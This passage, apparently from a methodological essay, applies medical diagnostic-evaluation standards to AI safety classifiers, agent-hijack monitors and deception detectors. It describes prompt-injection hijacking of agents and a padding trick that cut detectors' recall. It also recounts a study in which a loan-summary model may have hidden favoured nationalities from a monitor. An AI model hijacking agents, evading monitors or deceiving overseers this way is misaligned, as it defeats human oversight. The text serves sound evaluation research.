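The problem is still common in medicine. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* rates 8 of 17 diagnostic studies at high risk of bias for how they selected patients. Almost all of them got that rating because they compared people with established cancer, often with symptoms, to healthy volunteers. In one study the volunteers were hospital staff attending occupational health checks. The review was about screening adults without symptoms, which is much harder than telling those two groups apart.

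General chat benchmarks provide easy negative cases for a detector, as healthy hospital staff do for a diagnostic test. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tests a guard's false alarms on prompts from three such benchmarks, which cover writing, reasoning and general knowledge. The guard correctly passed 98% of them, the same as Llama Guard, while another guard passed only 88%. This is useful evidence that the guard leaves ordinary requests alone, but it gives little idea of how the guard would treat a nurse's question about overdose thresholds or a novelist's question about poisons.

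Detector A's false positive rate of 5% could be a weighted average of 2% on ordinary messages and 32% on the one harmless message in ten that looks harmful. The developer's published rate could then be anywhere from 2%, if the test data contained only ordinary messages, to 32%, if it contained only harmless messages that look harmful.

For each unsafe example, Kang and colleagues had a language model write a safe counterpart on the same topic, which might mention something sensitive but did not break the rule. Researchers call such harmless cases hard negatives. They are much better than bland prompts for testing whether a guard can tell harm from a sensitive topic. But a set of only hard negatives will probably overstate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so spectrum bias can also make a detector look worse than it is.

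If the two classes are collected separately, the detector may also learn to recognise where the data came from. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) found this in detecting AI-generated images, in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. Their system had an AUROC of 0.99 on 2,000 pictures of faces, half real and half synthetic. But the two halves had different histories of JPEG compression, and a program could separate them from the file headers alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, none of their models was distinguishable from guessing, although such a small set leaves wide margins of error.

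Medical researchers partly address this problem with the nested case-control design. They start with a defined group and establish who has the condition. They then run the test on everyone who has it and on a random sample of those who don't. Because they know what fraction they sampled, they can weight the results to represent the original group.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* with 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Of these, 289 had a clot and 1,006 did not. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of the patients with clots. When they sampled 289 of the patients without clots, the test was typically abnormal in 178. Without weighting, the precision is 271 / (271 + 178), or 60%. But each sampled patient without a clot represents 3.48 such patients in the full group.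 With that weight, the precision is 271 / (271 + 3.48 × 178), or 30%, the same as in the full group. In an ordinary case-control study, researchers don't know the sampling fraction, so they can't make this correction.

The reverse is true for detectors, which take little effort to run, while labelling messages takes a lot. Developers could run the detector on a full day of traffic, then label random samples of the flagged and unflagged messages. For detector A, labelling 200 of the 585 flagged messages would put its precision at roughly 11% to 21%. Recall is much harder to estimate this way. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged messages are harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would expect to find about one. Developers therefore have a good reason to collect harmful cases separately when they measure recall. They have much less reason to collect harmless cases separately when they measure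 the false positive rate, because ordinary traffic contains plenty of them.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Most test sets contain a much higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. This greatly raises precision but doesn't directly affect recall or the false positive rate, since each is calculated within one class.

In any batch of messages, the share that are harmful and flagged is the prevalence times the recall. The share that are harmless and flagged is one minus the prevalence, times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

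precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

With detector A's recall of 90% and false positive rate of 5%, 10,000 messages would give these results:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

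A developer could truthfully report a precision of about 95% on a balanced test set, but more than 98% of the same classifier's alerts would be false for a customer with one harmful message in a thousand.

The same result is easier to work with as odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 / 5 = 18 for detector A. At a prevalence of 1%, an alert raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which is again a probability of 15.4%. For at least half of detector A's alerts to be correct, at least one message in 19 must be harmful.

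When harm is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than catching the last few harmful messages. At a prevalence of 1%, raising detector A's recall to 100% would increase its precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%. Halving its false positive rate instead would increase precision to 26.7%.

The formula holds only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same as prevalence changes. In medicine, they often change. A clinic where a disease is rarer may also see milder cases, which the test is more likely to miss. Detectors could have the same problem if, for instance, services with fewer attacks also get subtler ones.

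### Abbasi and colleagues' tests of hijack detectors

Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that use the record of an agent's tool calls to detect whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request.

They first audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one, such as an outside set with attacks but no harmless sessions. Only one evaluation considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

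Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on detectors they trained themselves. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic agent sessions from five domains, including banking and coding. Most of their results come from a test portion with 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 hard negatives. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, without looking at the test data.

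One detector was a simple statistical model that used tool names and general features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many calls it made. It had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be correct, a precision of 0.076. A small neural network that read the tool calls in order had a higher AUROC (0.936) and precision (0.238), but it caught only 68% of hijacked sessions instead of the intended 80%.

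The choice of harmless sessions mattered about as much as the attack rate. The simple model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The published precision of 0.076 depends on a mix in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, and nobody knows whether real traffic has a similar mix.

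#### Tools the detector has never seen

Companies regularly give their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool from the training data. They then hid the names of more and more tools and recorded how the AUROC changed.

| Detector | All tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Simple model with tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 |
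| Simple model without tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely, with the crossover near 50% coverage. A buyer who chose the best detector on familiar tools would have the worst one after replacing all those tools. The thresholds also failed, and the neural network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

Most of the reversal occurred because every tool in the network's training data was known, so the network never learned what its "unknown tool" input meant. Abbasi and colleagues retrained it with a fifth of the tool names randomly replaced by the unknown marker. With no tools known, the retrained network had an AUROC of 0.794, and its false positive rate stayed at or below 7%. Retraining did not reduce its performance on familiar tools. Developers can fix this fault in the development data once they know about it, but a test set containing only familiar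 tools would not reveal it.

The model without tool names was not safe either, because it relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and an attacker writes some of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut the recall of the simple model with tool names from 77% to 3%, and the neural network's to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

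#### A second benchmark

None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark from which Abbasi and colleagues took recorded runs of five commercial models. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The same designs could do the task when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on part of AgentDojo and tested them on other user tasks there, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996.

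The best of these detectors only counted words and phrases, and it seems to have learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A rule that only searched for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998, so, as with the JPEG headers, a near-perfect score reflected the dataset more than the detector.

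How researchers treat failed attacks also affects the result. In 4,987 AgentDojo runs, the agent faced an attack but did not carry it out. Counting these runs as harmless raised the simple model's AUROC from 0.47 to 0.63, because the model scored failed attacks lower than ordinary runs.

One detector worked on both benchmarks. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either dataset. Running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. This figure may be slightly high, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule would still have a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift, so even a monitor that transfers well needs to be tested where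 it will be used before anyone relies on its alerts.

#### The checklist and its limits

Abbasi and colleagues turn their findings into seven recommendations:

- Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and average precision across thresholds, both at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
- Describe the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the recall for each attack pattern.
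- Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
- Set thresholds without the test data and show how they perform on each test set. If tools may be new, train the detector to handle unknown ones.
- Include a simple text-based detector to show how much of the benchmark it can solve from surface wording, and vary any cues that an attacker controls.
- When a detector is tested on a second benchmark, also train and test one within that benchmark, and explain how failed attacks are labelled.
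- Test released monitors in the same way, including their built-in decision rule.

Some of these recommendations have stronger evidence than others. The effect of prevalence is arithmetic and will apply to any detector, but the finding about unseen tools is less certain. AgentDrift is synthetic, and its domains share no tools, which is an extreme case. When Abbasi and colleagues held out parts of AgentDojo in a similar way, they did not consistently find the reversal between the two simple models. The failed transfer comes from testing one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with only 392 harmless AgentDojo runs. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the study can't show which difference caused the failure.

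Abbasi and colleagues mostly tested simple detectors of their own and a rebuilt version of one published design, so their figures don't describe the detectors in the audit. They scored whole sessions after the fact and did not test attackers who adapt. They also knew many of the approximate results before they wrote their final analysis plans, except the one for AlignmentCheck. The audit was not a systematic review, so other evaluations may do better.

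### When the real prevalence is unknown

Developers may object that they can't report precision for real traffic because they don't know what share of it is harmful. Those who do know may want to keep that share confidential, and it would differ for each customer.

This is a good reason not to publish a single figure for precision in deployment, but developers can still publish recall, the false positive rate and a table of precision at several prevalences, like the one for detector A above. A customer can then find the row with the prevalence closest to that of their own traffic, without the developer revealing how many users are attempting harm.

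Customers who don't know their own prevalence can estimate it from the share of messages that the detector flags. The estimate is that share minus the false positive rate, divided by the recall minus the false positive rate. For detector A this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%. But a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the rate on the customer's traffic were actually 5.5%, the answer would be 0.4%, and if it were 4.5%, the answer would be 1.6%. Labelling a random sample of alerts is a safer way to find out how many are correct, and it doesn't require knowing the prevalence.

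Reporting precision at several prevalences does not account for differences in the mix of harmless messages. If detector A wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages and 32% of lookalikes (harmless messages that look dangerous), its precision at a prevalence of 1% could range from 3% to 31%, depending on the mix. It would be nearer 3% at a hospital or a cybersecurity firm, where lookalikes are common. Developers should therefore publish the false positive rate for each kind of harmless message as well as the overall rate.

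### What to disclose about the data

A release could cover all of this in about half a page. The entries below are invented for detector A and use the figures already given for it.

| What to disclose | Example for detector A |
|---|---|
| Unit | One user message |
| Development data | 200,000 synthetic messages, half of them harmful, written by a named language model |
| Test data | 10,000 messages from one general chat service, sampled at random over one week |
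| Study design | Harmful and harmless messages collected together; no resampling |
| Exclusions | None; the 30 harmful messages that labellers found hard to judge are included |
| Prevalence in the test set | 1% |
| Recall by kind of harmful message | 99% of 70 clear cases; 70% of 30 hard cases |
| False positive rate by kind of harmless message | 2% of 8,910 ordinary messages; 32% of 990 that look harmful |
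| Precision at other prevalences | 67% at 10%; 15% at 1%; 1.8% at 0.1% |
| Not tested | Agent sessions, languages other than English, specialist services |

If developers collect harmful and harmless cases separately, they should give the source of each and, if known, the fraction they sampled. If they exclude cases, they should report how many harmful and harmless cases they removed at each step. For agent monitors, they should also report which tools the cases cover. Developers can report all of this without publishing the messages, so private or dangerous content is not a reason to omit it.

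## How the correct answers were decided

Detector A has a recall of 90% only because someone decided which 100 of its 10,000 test messages were harmful. If other people had made that decision, the figure could be different for exactly the same detector. PROBAST+AI's outcome domain has four questions about how researchers decide:

- Did they define and assess the outcome appropriately?
- Did they do so in a similar way for every participant?
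- Did they assess it without using or knowing the predictor data?
- Was the time between measuring the predictors and assessing the outcome appropriate?

*Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma* reproduces the 2019 version, which also included direct questions about whether researchers used a "prespecified or standard" outcome definition and whether they kept the predictors out of it. Under the matching items in STARD-AI, authors report who labelled the data and what experience the labellers had (item 12). They also describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and say whether they fixed its categories in advance (items 16a to 16c).

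The timing question is easy to answer for chat messages, because the text stays the same no matter when someone labels it. The other three questions are much harder.

### A policy instead of a biopsy

Whether a message is unsafe depends on a policy and on who applies it, so no test can settle the question the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is cancerous.

Most medical conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers often ask a panel of experts to make the diagnosis (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*). Kellerhuis and colleagues (2025) found that studies leave out details of these panels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They want STARD and TRIPOD extended to cover these details.

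A panel diagnosing heart failure is trying to establish a fact about the patient, and the course of the illness may later prove the panel wrong. A panel that calls a joke about poison unsafe can be proved wrong only if it misread the written policy. That policy is therefore part of a detector's reference standard, and a developer who doesn't publish it has not met item 16a.

Annotators usually need practice before they can apply a policy consistently. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which presents a guard for models that reason about images and text, had three experts label 50 samples and then discuss them until they agreed. On their three-level scale, "harmful" meant detailed guidance for a harmful act, and "safe" meant a refusal or a reasonable alternative. "Potentially harmful" covered answers that showed willingness to help but lacked concrete steps, and harmless advice that someone could misuse.

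Refining the definitions this way is sensible if it happens before the main labelling, but it would be a problem if developers did it after seeing which cases their detector got wrong. The middle level creates a similar temptation, because a yes/no score requires counting "potentially harmful" as either a yes or a no. Developers who decide after seeing both results can publish the better one, so it matters whether they fixed the categories in advance.

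### How often annotators agree

Several recent safety datasets report agreement figures for their labels. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) labels what a guard should do with a request or an answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) had a second radiologist relabel possible answers to medical questions. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) had outside annotators judge whether pieces of context were a valid basis for an agent's action. *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of whether chat assistants notice time-sensitive safety problems, had one person check labels produced by language models and fixed rules.

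| Source | Labels | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Allow, warn, review or refuse | 85.5% of 27,819 labels |
| *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* | Unsafe or not | 79.4% |
| The same | High-risk or not | 59.8% |
| *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* | Four labels, including "invalid" | 67.1%; kappa 0.61 |
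| *Before You Continue* | Whether the reply caught the problem | Kappa 0.53 |

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the PROBAST raters' scores. Percentages without that correction can mislead, because two people who each flipped a coin would agree on a yes/no label half the time. The radiologists' 59.8% agreement on "high-risk" is not much better than that. In *Guarding with Judgment*, about 65% of the labels that the annotators agreed on were "allow", and agreement is easier to reach when one answer is so common.

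*GuardTrace-VL* reports a kappa of 0.74 for cases that the three experts had each first labeled differently. Since those first labels all differed, the 0.74 presumably comes from labels the experts gave after discussing the cases. It is therefore weak evidence that a fourth expert would agree with them.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort a detector's measured recall when harm is rare. Suppose the annotators label all 100 harmful messages in detector A's test set correctly but also mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones as harmful. The test set now has 199 messages labelled harmful. Detector A flags 90 of the 100 that really are harmful and, if the mistakes are random, about 5 of the other 99, so its measured recall falls from 90% to 48%. If the mislabelled messages are all harmless ones that look harmful, of which detector A flags 32%, its measured recall is 61%. The false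 positive rate hardly changes in the first case and drops slightly in the second.

A detector that matches the published labels more often than a second expert does has probably learned the original annotators' habits along with the policy. In the radiology study, the main results use only the first radiologist's labels. The agreement figures don't show how much those results would change with the second radiologist's labels, and in Afrasyab's study a change of judge nearly halved the effect.

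#### What a single label hides

When developers settle disagreements by majority vote, a message that two of three annotators called harmful gets the same label as one that all three called harmful. Readers then can't tell whether a detector misses obvious threats or only cases that people argue about. A buyer with a stricter policy than the developer's also can't find the borderline messages and relabel them. And a detector's score of 0.6 may look wrong when it correctly reflects that people would disagree about the message.

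*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges and guard models, keeps "disputed" as a third label next to "safe" and "unsafe". STARD-AI's item 19, on indeterminate results, requires developers who do this to report how they score a detector on the disputed cases. The simplest solution is to publish every annotator's vote and report recall separately for unanimous and divided cases. This takes almost no extra work, since the developers already have the votes.

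It also helps to record how each label was decided, so that readers can check whether a detector does better on labels that a model helped decide. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), every final label has a field showing whether it came from a majority vote, a median or an AI-assisted decision.

### Cases that nobody checks

Partial verification occurs when only some of the cases get the reference standard, usually the ones the test flagged. A company might have staff review every alert from its guard model but never look at the messages the guard let through. For detector A, the staff would review 585 alerts and find 90 harmful messages. If the company counted the other 9,415 messages as harmless, it would report a recall of 100%. The precision would still be correct, because staff had checked every alert.

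*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a medical study with the same problem. The researchers screened children for rheumatic heart disease and gave a confirmatory heart scan to every child who screened positive, but only to a random sample of those who screened negative. They then estimated the missing diagnoses from each child's screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade.

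Detector developers can similarly use the detector's scores to choose which unflagged messages to review, since a purely random sample finds very few misses. If eight of detector A's ten misses are among the 500 unflagged messages with the highest scores, reviewing those 500 would find all eight. The developers would still need to review a random sample of the rest, weighted to represent all of them, because harmful messages with very low scores are the detector's worst failures.

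Developers can also check labels selectively when they build a dataset. In *Guarding with Judgment*, adjudicators reviewed the 4,032 labels on which the two annotators disagreed and 932 on which the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed. They did not review the other 22,855. Selective checking finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses any that both annotators and the model make.

*Before You Continue* is a clearer example of labeling different cases in different ways. In one dataset, a rule-based screen assigned 13,223 of the 41,367 labels, and language models assigned most of the rest. The human auditor disagreed with the labels most often on the control cases, where the problem had been removed from the conversation. In eleven of these, the auditor thought the assistant had still raised the missing problem, contrary to the recorded label. Four of those eleven labels came from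 the rules and seven from a model. An assessor would need this breakdown by label source to answer PROBAST+AI's question about whether cases were treated similarly.

### When the detector helps decide the answer

Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, describe expert panels that use all the available information about a patient, including the result of the test under study. Researchers then score the test against an answer it helped decide, which usually makes it look too accurate. This problem, called incorporation bias, also occurs when the outcome is defined partly by the predictors. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention* found this overlap in five studies. In one example, the outcome included heart failure, and the predictors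 included measurements that doctors use to diagnose it.

The effect on a detector's scores can be very large, even though the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose annotators can't agree on the 30 hard harmful messages in detector A's test set, and the developers use detector A's output to settle the labels. It flags 21, which are then labelled harmful, and passes nine, which are labelled harmless. Its recall is now 90 out of 91, or 98.9%. If the annotators also disagreed about the 990 harmless messages that look harmful, settling those labels the same way would turn 317 false alerts into correct ones and raise precision from 15% to 70%.

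Few developers would do this openly, but they can get a similar result by using one model family for both the labels and the guard. Suppose a large language model labels the training and test data, and the developers then train a smaller model from the same family to be the guard. If the large model wrongly labels a nurse's question about overdoses as harmful, the guard will probably learn to do the same. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the guard's wrong answer is scored as correct.

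*Who Judges the Judges?* is somewhat exposed to this problem because language models help decide its labels, and it tests language models that judge safety. A guard related to one of the deciding models could have an unfair advantage. To reduce this risk, three safety experts inspect a sample from each level of model agreement without seeing the models' labels. An expert's label overrides the models' labels, but this check doesn't cover items outside the sample.

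Using judges from several model families is better than using judges from one, but agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Before You Continue*, automated judges agreed with each other on 96.6% of replies, a kappa of 0.93. The human auditor's agreement with the recorded labels was only 0.71 over all 144 sampled replies, and 0.53 on the labels that the paper uses. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 0.93 is for two categories and the 0.71 is for four, and a single auditor can also be wrong. Still, developers who report only agreement between models leave out the figure readers need most, which is agreement with human labels. They should have people label a random part of the test set and report the detector's performance on it separately.

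### What can replace blinding

In a medical study, a pathologist can examine a biopsy without knowing the result of the blood test under study. Moons, de Groot and colleagues note that this blinding matters most when the outcome needs subjective interpretation and much less for an outcome like death. Even in medicine, researchers often don't report whether they used it. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* found no information on blinding for 79 of 152 machine-learning models (52%) and for 14 of 19 tests on outside data.

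For a guard model, the predictor is the message itself, and nobody can decide whether a message is harmful without reading it. An assessor who applied PROBAST+AI's third question literally would have to answer "no" for every guard model, so the answers wouldn't distinguish careful studies from careless ones. But blinding is meant to stop the test from influencing the correct answer, and developers can still keep annotators from seeing the detector's output, any earlier labels, each other's decisions and the source of the message.

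*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* used three outside annotators, who did not see the model's scores, the original labels or each other's decisions. In *Before You Continue*, the auditor had to commit to a label before seeing the recorded one. Showing the recorded label afterwards also lets the auditor explain any disagreement, which helps find errors.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent traces, did not blind its reviewers. Two graduate students reviewed each trace with its existing labels visible, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the 1,000 safe/unsafe verdicts (0.5%), while blinded annotators in the other studies disagreed far more often. The tasks are different, and ATBench's traces may be clearer, but people also tend to accept a label they have already seen. *ATBench* describes the review as a correction of the dataset,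 not a measure of agreement, so the 0.5% is not a sound estimate of the error rate in its labels.

Labeling can come closer to real blinding for agent monitors. A monitor that checks a command before it runs has only the history and the proposed command. Annotators can also see what the command did, so they can base the label on evidence the monitor never had, such as deleted files or a leaked password. They need a rule for commands that looked reasonable at the time but turned out badly, or the monitor will be marked wrong for missing harm that could not have been predicted.

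Probes can meet the requirement in full, because annotators read the text and never see the activations.

### How much of the label can a model guess without the evidence?

A correct label is still a poor test if a detector can guess it from something irrelevant. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) checked six benchmarks of situational safety for this problem. In these benchmarks, a model receives an image and a request, and whether the combination is safe usually depends on the scene. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph a train is safe if the photographer is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are standing on the track.

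Barrios and Barrios tried to predict the labels without using the scene in the image. One method used only properties of the image file, such as its width, height and compression. Another gave a language model the request without the image.

The worst result was on the chat part of a benchmark called MSSBench. A rule that classified an image as unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%. The sizes differed because the safe images came from a standard photograph collection and the unsafe ones from web searches. The two classes in Singh and colleagues' face dataset also had different origins, which showed in their JPEG headers.

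File properties revealed little on the other five benchmarks, but two of them had different problems. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe versions of a case share one image, so only the request distinguishes them. A model given only the request had an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the fourteen open models that Barrios and Barrios tested did better without the image than with it. In MOSSBench, all 300 items in one part are safe and all 244 in the other are unsafe, so a model can classify an item correctly just by recognising which part it came from.

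One benchmark, VSCBench, had no such cue. On 150 pairs of simulated scenes with identical requests, a model had to use the image, and every open model scored close to chance.

These results don't prove that the commercial models relied on image size. On the 212 MSSBench cases where the size rule fails, none of them had a clear drop in accuracy. Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected set of 88 pairs with matched image sizes, where the rule scores 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92%, but this set is small and a weak signal remains in the file data. The open models were small, with under 10 billion parameters. The audit measured how predictable the labels are, not whether they are correct. For MSSBench, one annotator checked only 20 labels.

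Developers of safety classifiers could run the same check with little effort. For an output guard, they would try to predict the label from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues' early guard made little use of the response and still had an average F1 of 72.8%, which suggests that many public test sets would do badly on this check. For an agent monitor, they could try to predict the label from only the length of the trace or the names of the tools.

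Barrios and Barrios also show that the choice of outcome matters, because a model can score well on a test of whether it recognises danger but not on a test of whether it warns the user. They gave two small models 150 pairs of scenes and compared the probability of "unsafe" that each model assigned to the two scenes in a pair. Both models ranked the dangerous scene higher in at least 92% of pairs. But when the models answered the user's request, one of them mentioned a risk for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and the other mentioned a risk for about a quarter of the scenes of each kind. Three language models from different families judged these answers without seeing the scene or its label, and two people who checked 100 answers agreed with the majority verdict on 94% and 96% of them.

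### Deception detectors

People may agree on a definition of deception and still be unable to tell whether a case fits it, whereas with harmful requests they can see the whole message and disagree about the policy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test such a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, researchers need to know what the system believes and wants.

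Smith and colleagues describe three reasons why a case that looks like strategic deception may not be.

Behaviour that misleads others may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to react to the name. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. Researchers can look for this difference by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes with the other party's beliefs, but each case needs a separate investigation.

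Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might just have picked up a wording habit. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say the question would need investigation.

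The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether such prompts were realistic, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. These responses are suggestive but not conclusive, since the question may have made the models suspicious.

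Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim was false but not deceptive, and a researcher who compared the claim with what Gemini says in other conversations would wrongly label it deceptive.

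They then consider five ways around these problems.

| Workaround | Advantage | Why they find it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish the belief, and roleplay is still ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear | Any deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
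| Train a chosen belief into the model | Researchers know what they tried to teach | They must still check that the model believes it, and training may produce only a reflex |
| Study deception in ordinary use | Actions can reveal more about beliefs than words do | There are more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of the harder cases |

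The second workaround is the most useful for models that need to reason in writing before carrying out a complicated plan. But it can't show whether a detector does more than recognise written plans, which an ordinary language model could do by reading them. If future models can plan without writing, a detector tested this way could fail without anyone noticing.

The best reply from researchers who test these detectors is to aim for a narrower target. Kretschmar and colleagues, whose work Smith and colleagues discuss, study lying, which they define as saying something the model believes is false. Researchers can often establish what a model believes by asking it the same question in several ways when it has no reason to lie, and they don't have to prove that it had a plan. Smith and colleagues accept that this narrower target is probably easier and that a reliable lie detector would be valuable.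 Investigators could question a model after a suspicious action and check its answers for lies.

They also found a problem with an early version of one of Kretschmar and colleagues' tests, which has since changed. In that version, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, often gave the wrong letter, which appears to be a lie to prevent harm. But it then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, so its response was closer to a clumsy refusal than to a lie.

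The narrower aim still suits a company that wants to know when its chatbot gives answers it believes are false. It helps less against strategic deception, which doesn't always require a false statement. The loan model, for example, could mislead its monitor through its choice of adjectives alone.

PROBAST+AI can accommodate both views because assessors rate bias and applicability separately. A careful study of lies told in roleplay could be at low risk of bias for that outcome, but an assessor who wanted to catch a model secretly working against its developers would still record high concern about applicability. To make these separate ratings possible, the classifier's developers have to name the outcome they tested, such as "instructed lies in fictional scenarios", rather than call it "deception".

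## Data leakage and testing on new sources

Suppose detector A's developers had trained it on the same 10,000 messages they tested it on. Its 90% recall would then partly measure how closely it had been fitted to those messages. Moons and colleagues call such a figure apparent performance and distinguish it from the results of internal and external validation. In internal validation, developers test the detector on cases from the development dataset that they left out of training. They can set part of the data aside or use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In external validation, they test on data from a source that played no part in development.

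The word "validation" means different things in medicine and machine learning. Medical researchers use validation data to test a finished model, while machine learning developers usually use a "validation set" to choose a model's settings and keep a separate "test set" for the end. A doctor who reads that a detector did well "on the validation set" could easily mistake a tuning result for an independent test.

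A classifier can score much lower on a new source than on its validation set, as Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) found with their own detector in *GuardNet*. It detects jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions). Its F1 was 0.92 on a validation set of 50 prompts generated by a language model. But they had chosen the threshold that gave the best F1 on those prompts, and at the default threshold the F1 was 0.77. On 200 unseen prompts from a public benchmark, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.714. Half of those prompts are harmless, so a detector that flagged all 200 would have scored 0.667.

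Four of the PROBAST+AI questions about analysis deal with these problems:

- **4.1:** "Was model evaluation based on only apparent performance avoided?"
- **4.2:** "Was there evidence that the sample size was reasonable?"
- **4.5:** If developers split their data into training and test sets, "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?"
- **4.6:** If they used a method such as cross-validation, "were all model development steps replicated in the resampling process?"

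Data leakage means that development data end up in the test set, which usually inflates the results. Question 4.5 applies only when developers split a dataset, but many developers test their detector on a separate public benchmark. An assessor could then answer "not applicable" even if the developers had also trained on that benchmark. For detectors, the question should cover every test set.

Question 4.6 applies to design choices as well as training. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) describes a probe that reads a guard model's activations at one layer. In each round of testing, Narendra compared layers using only that round's training data, which kept that round's test data out of the comparison. But the published figures use a single layer for all rounds, which Narendra chose by averaging the comparisons across rounds. Each source was in the training data for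 most rounds, so every test source had some influence on the choice. The effect is probably small, but a strict assessor would answer "probably no" to the question.

### How test cases get into the training data

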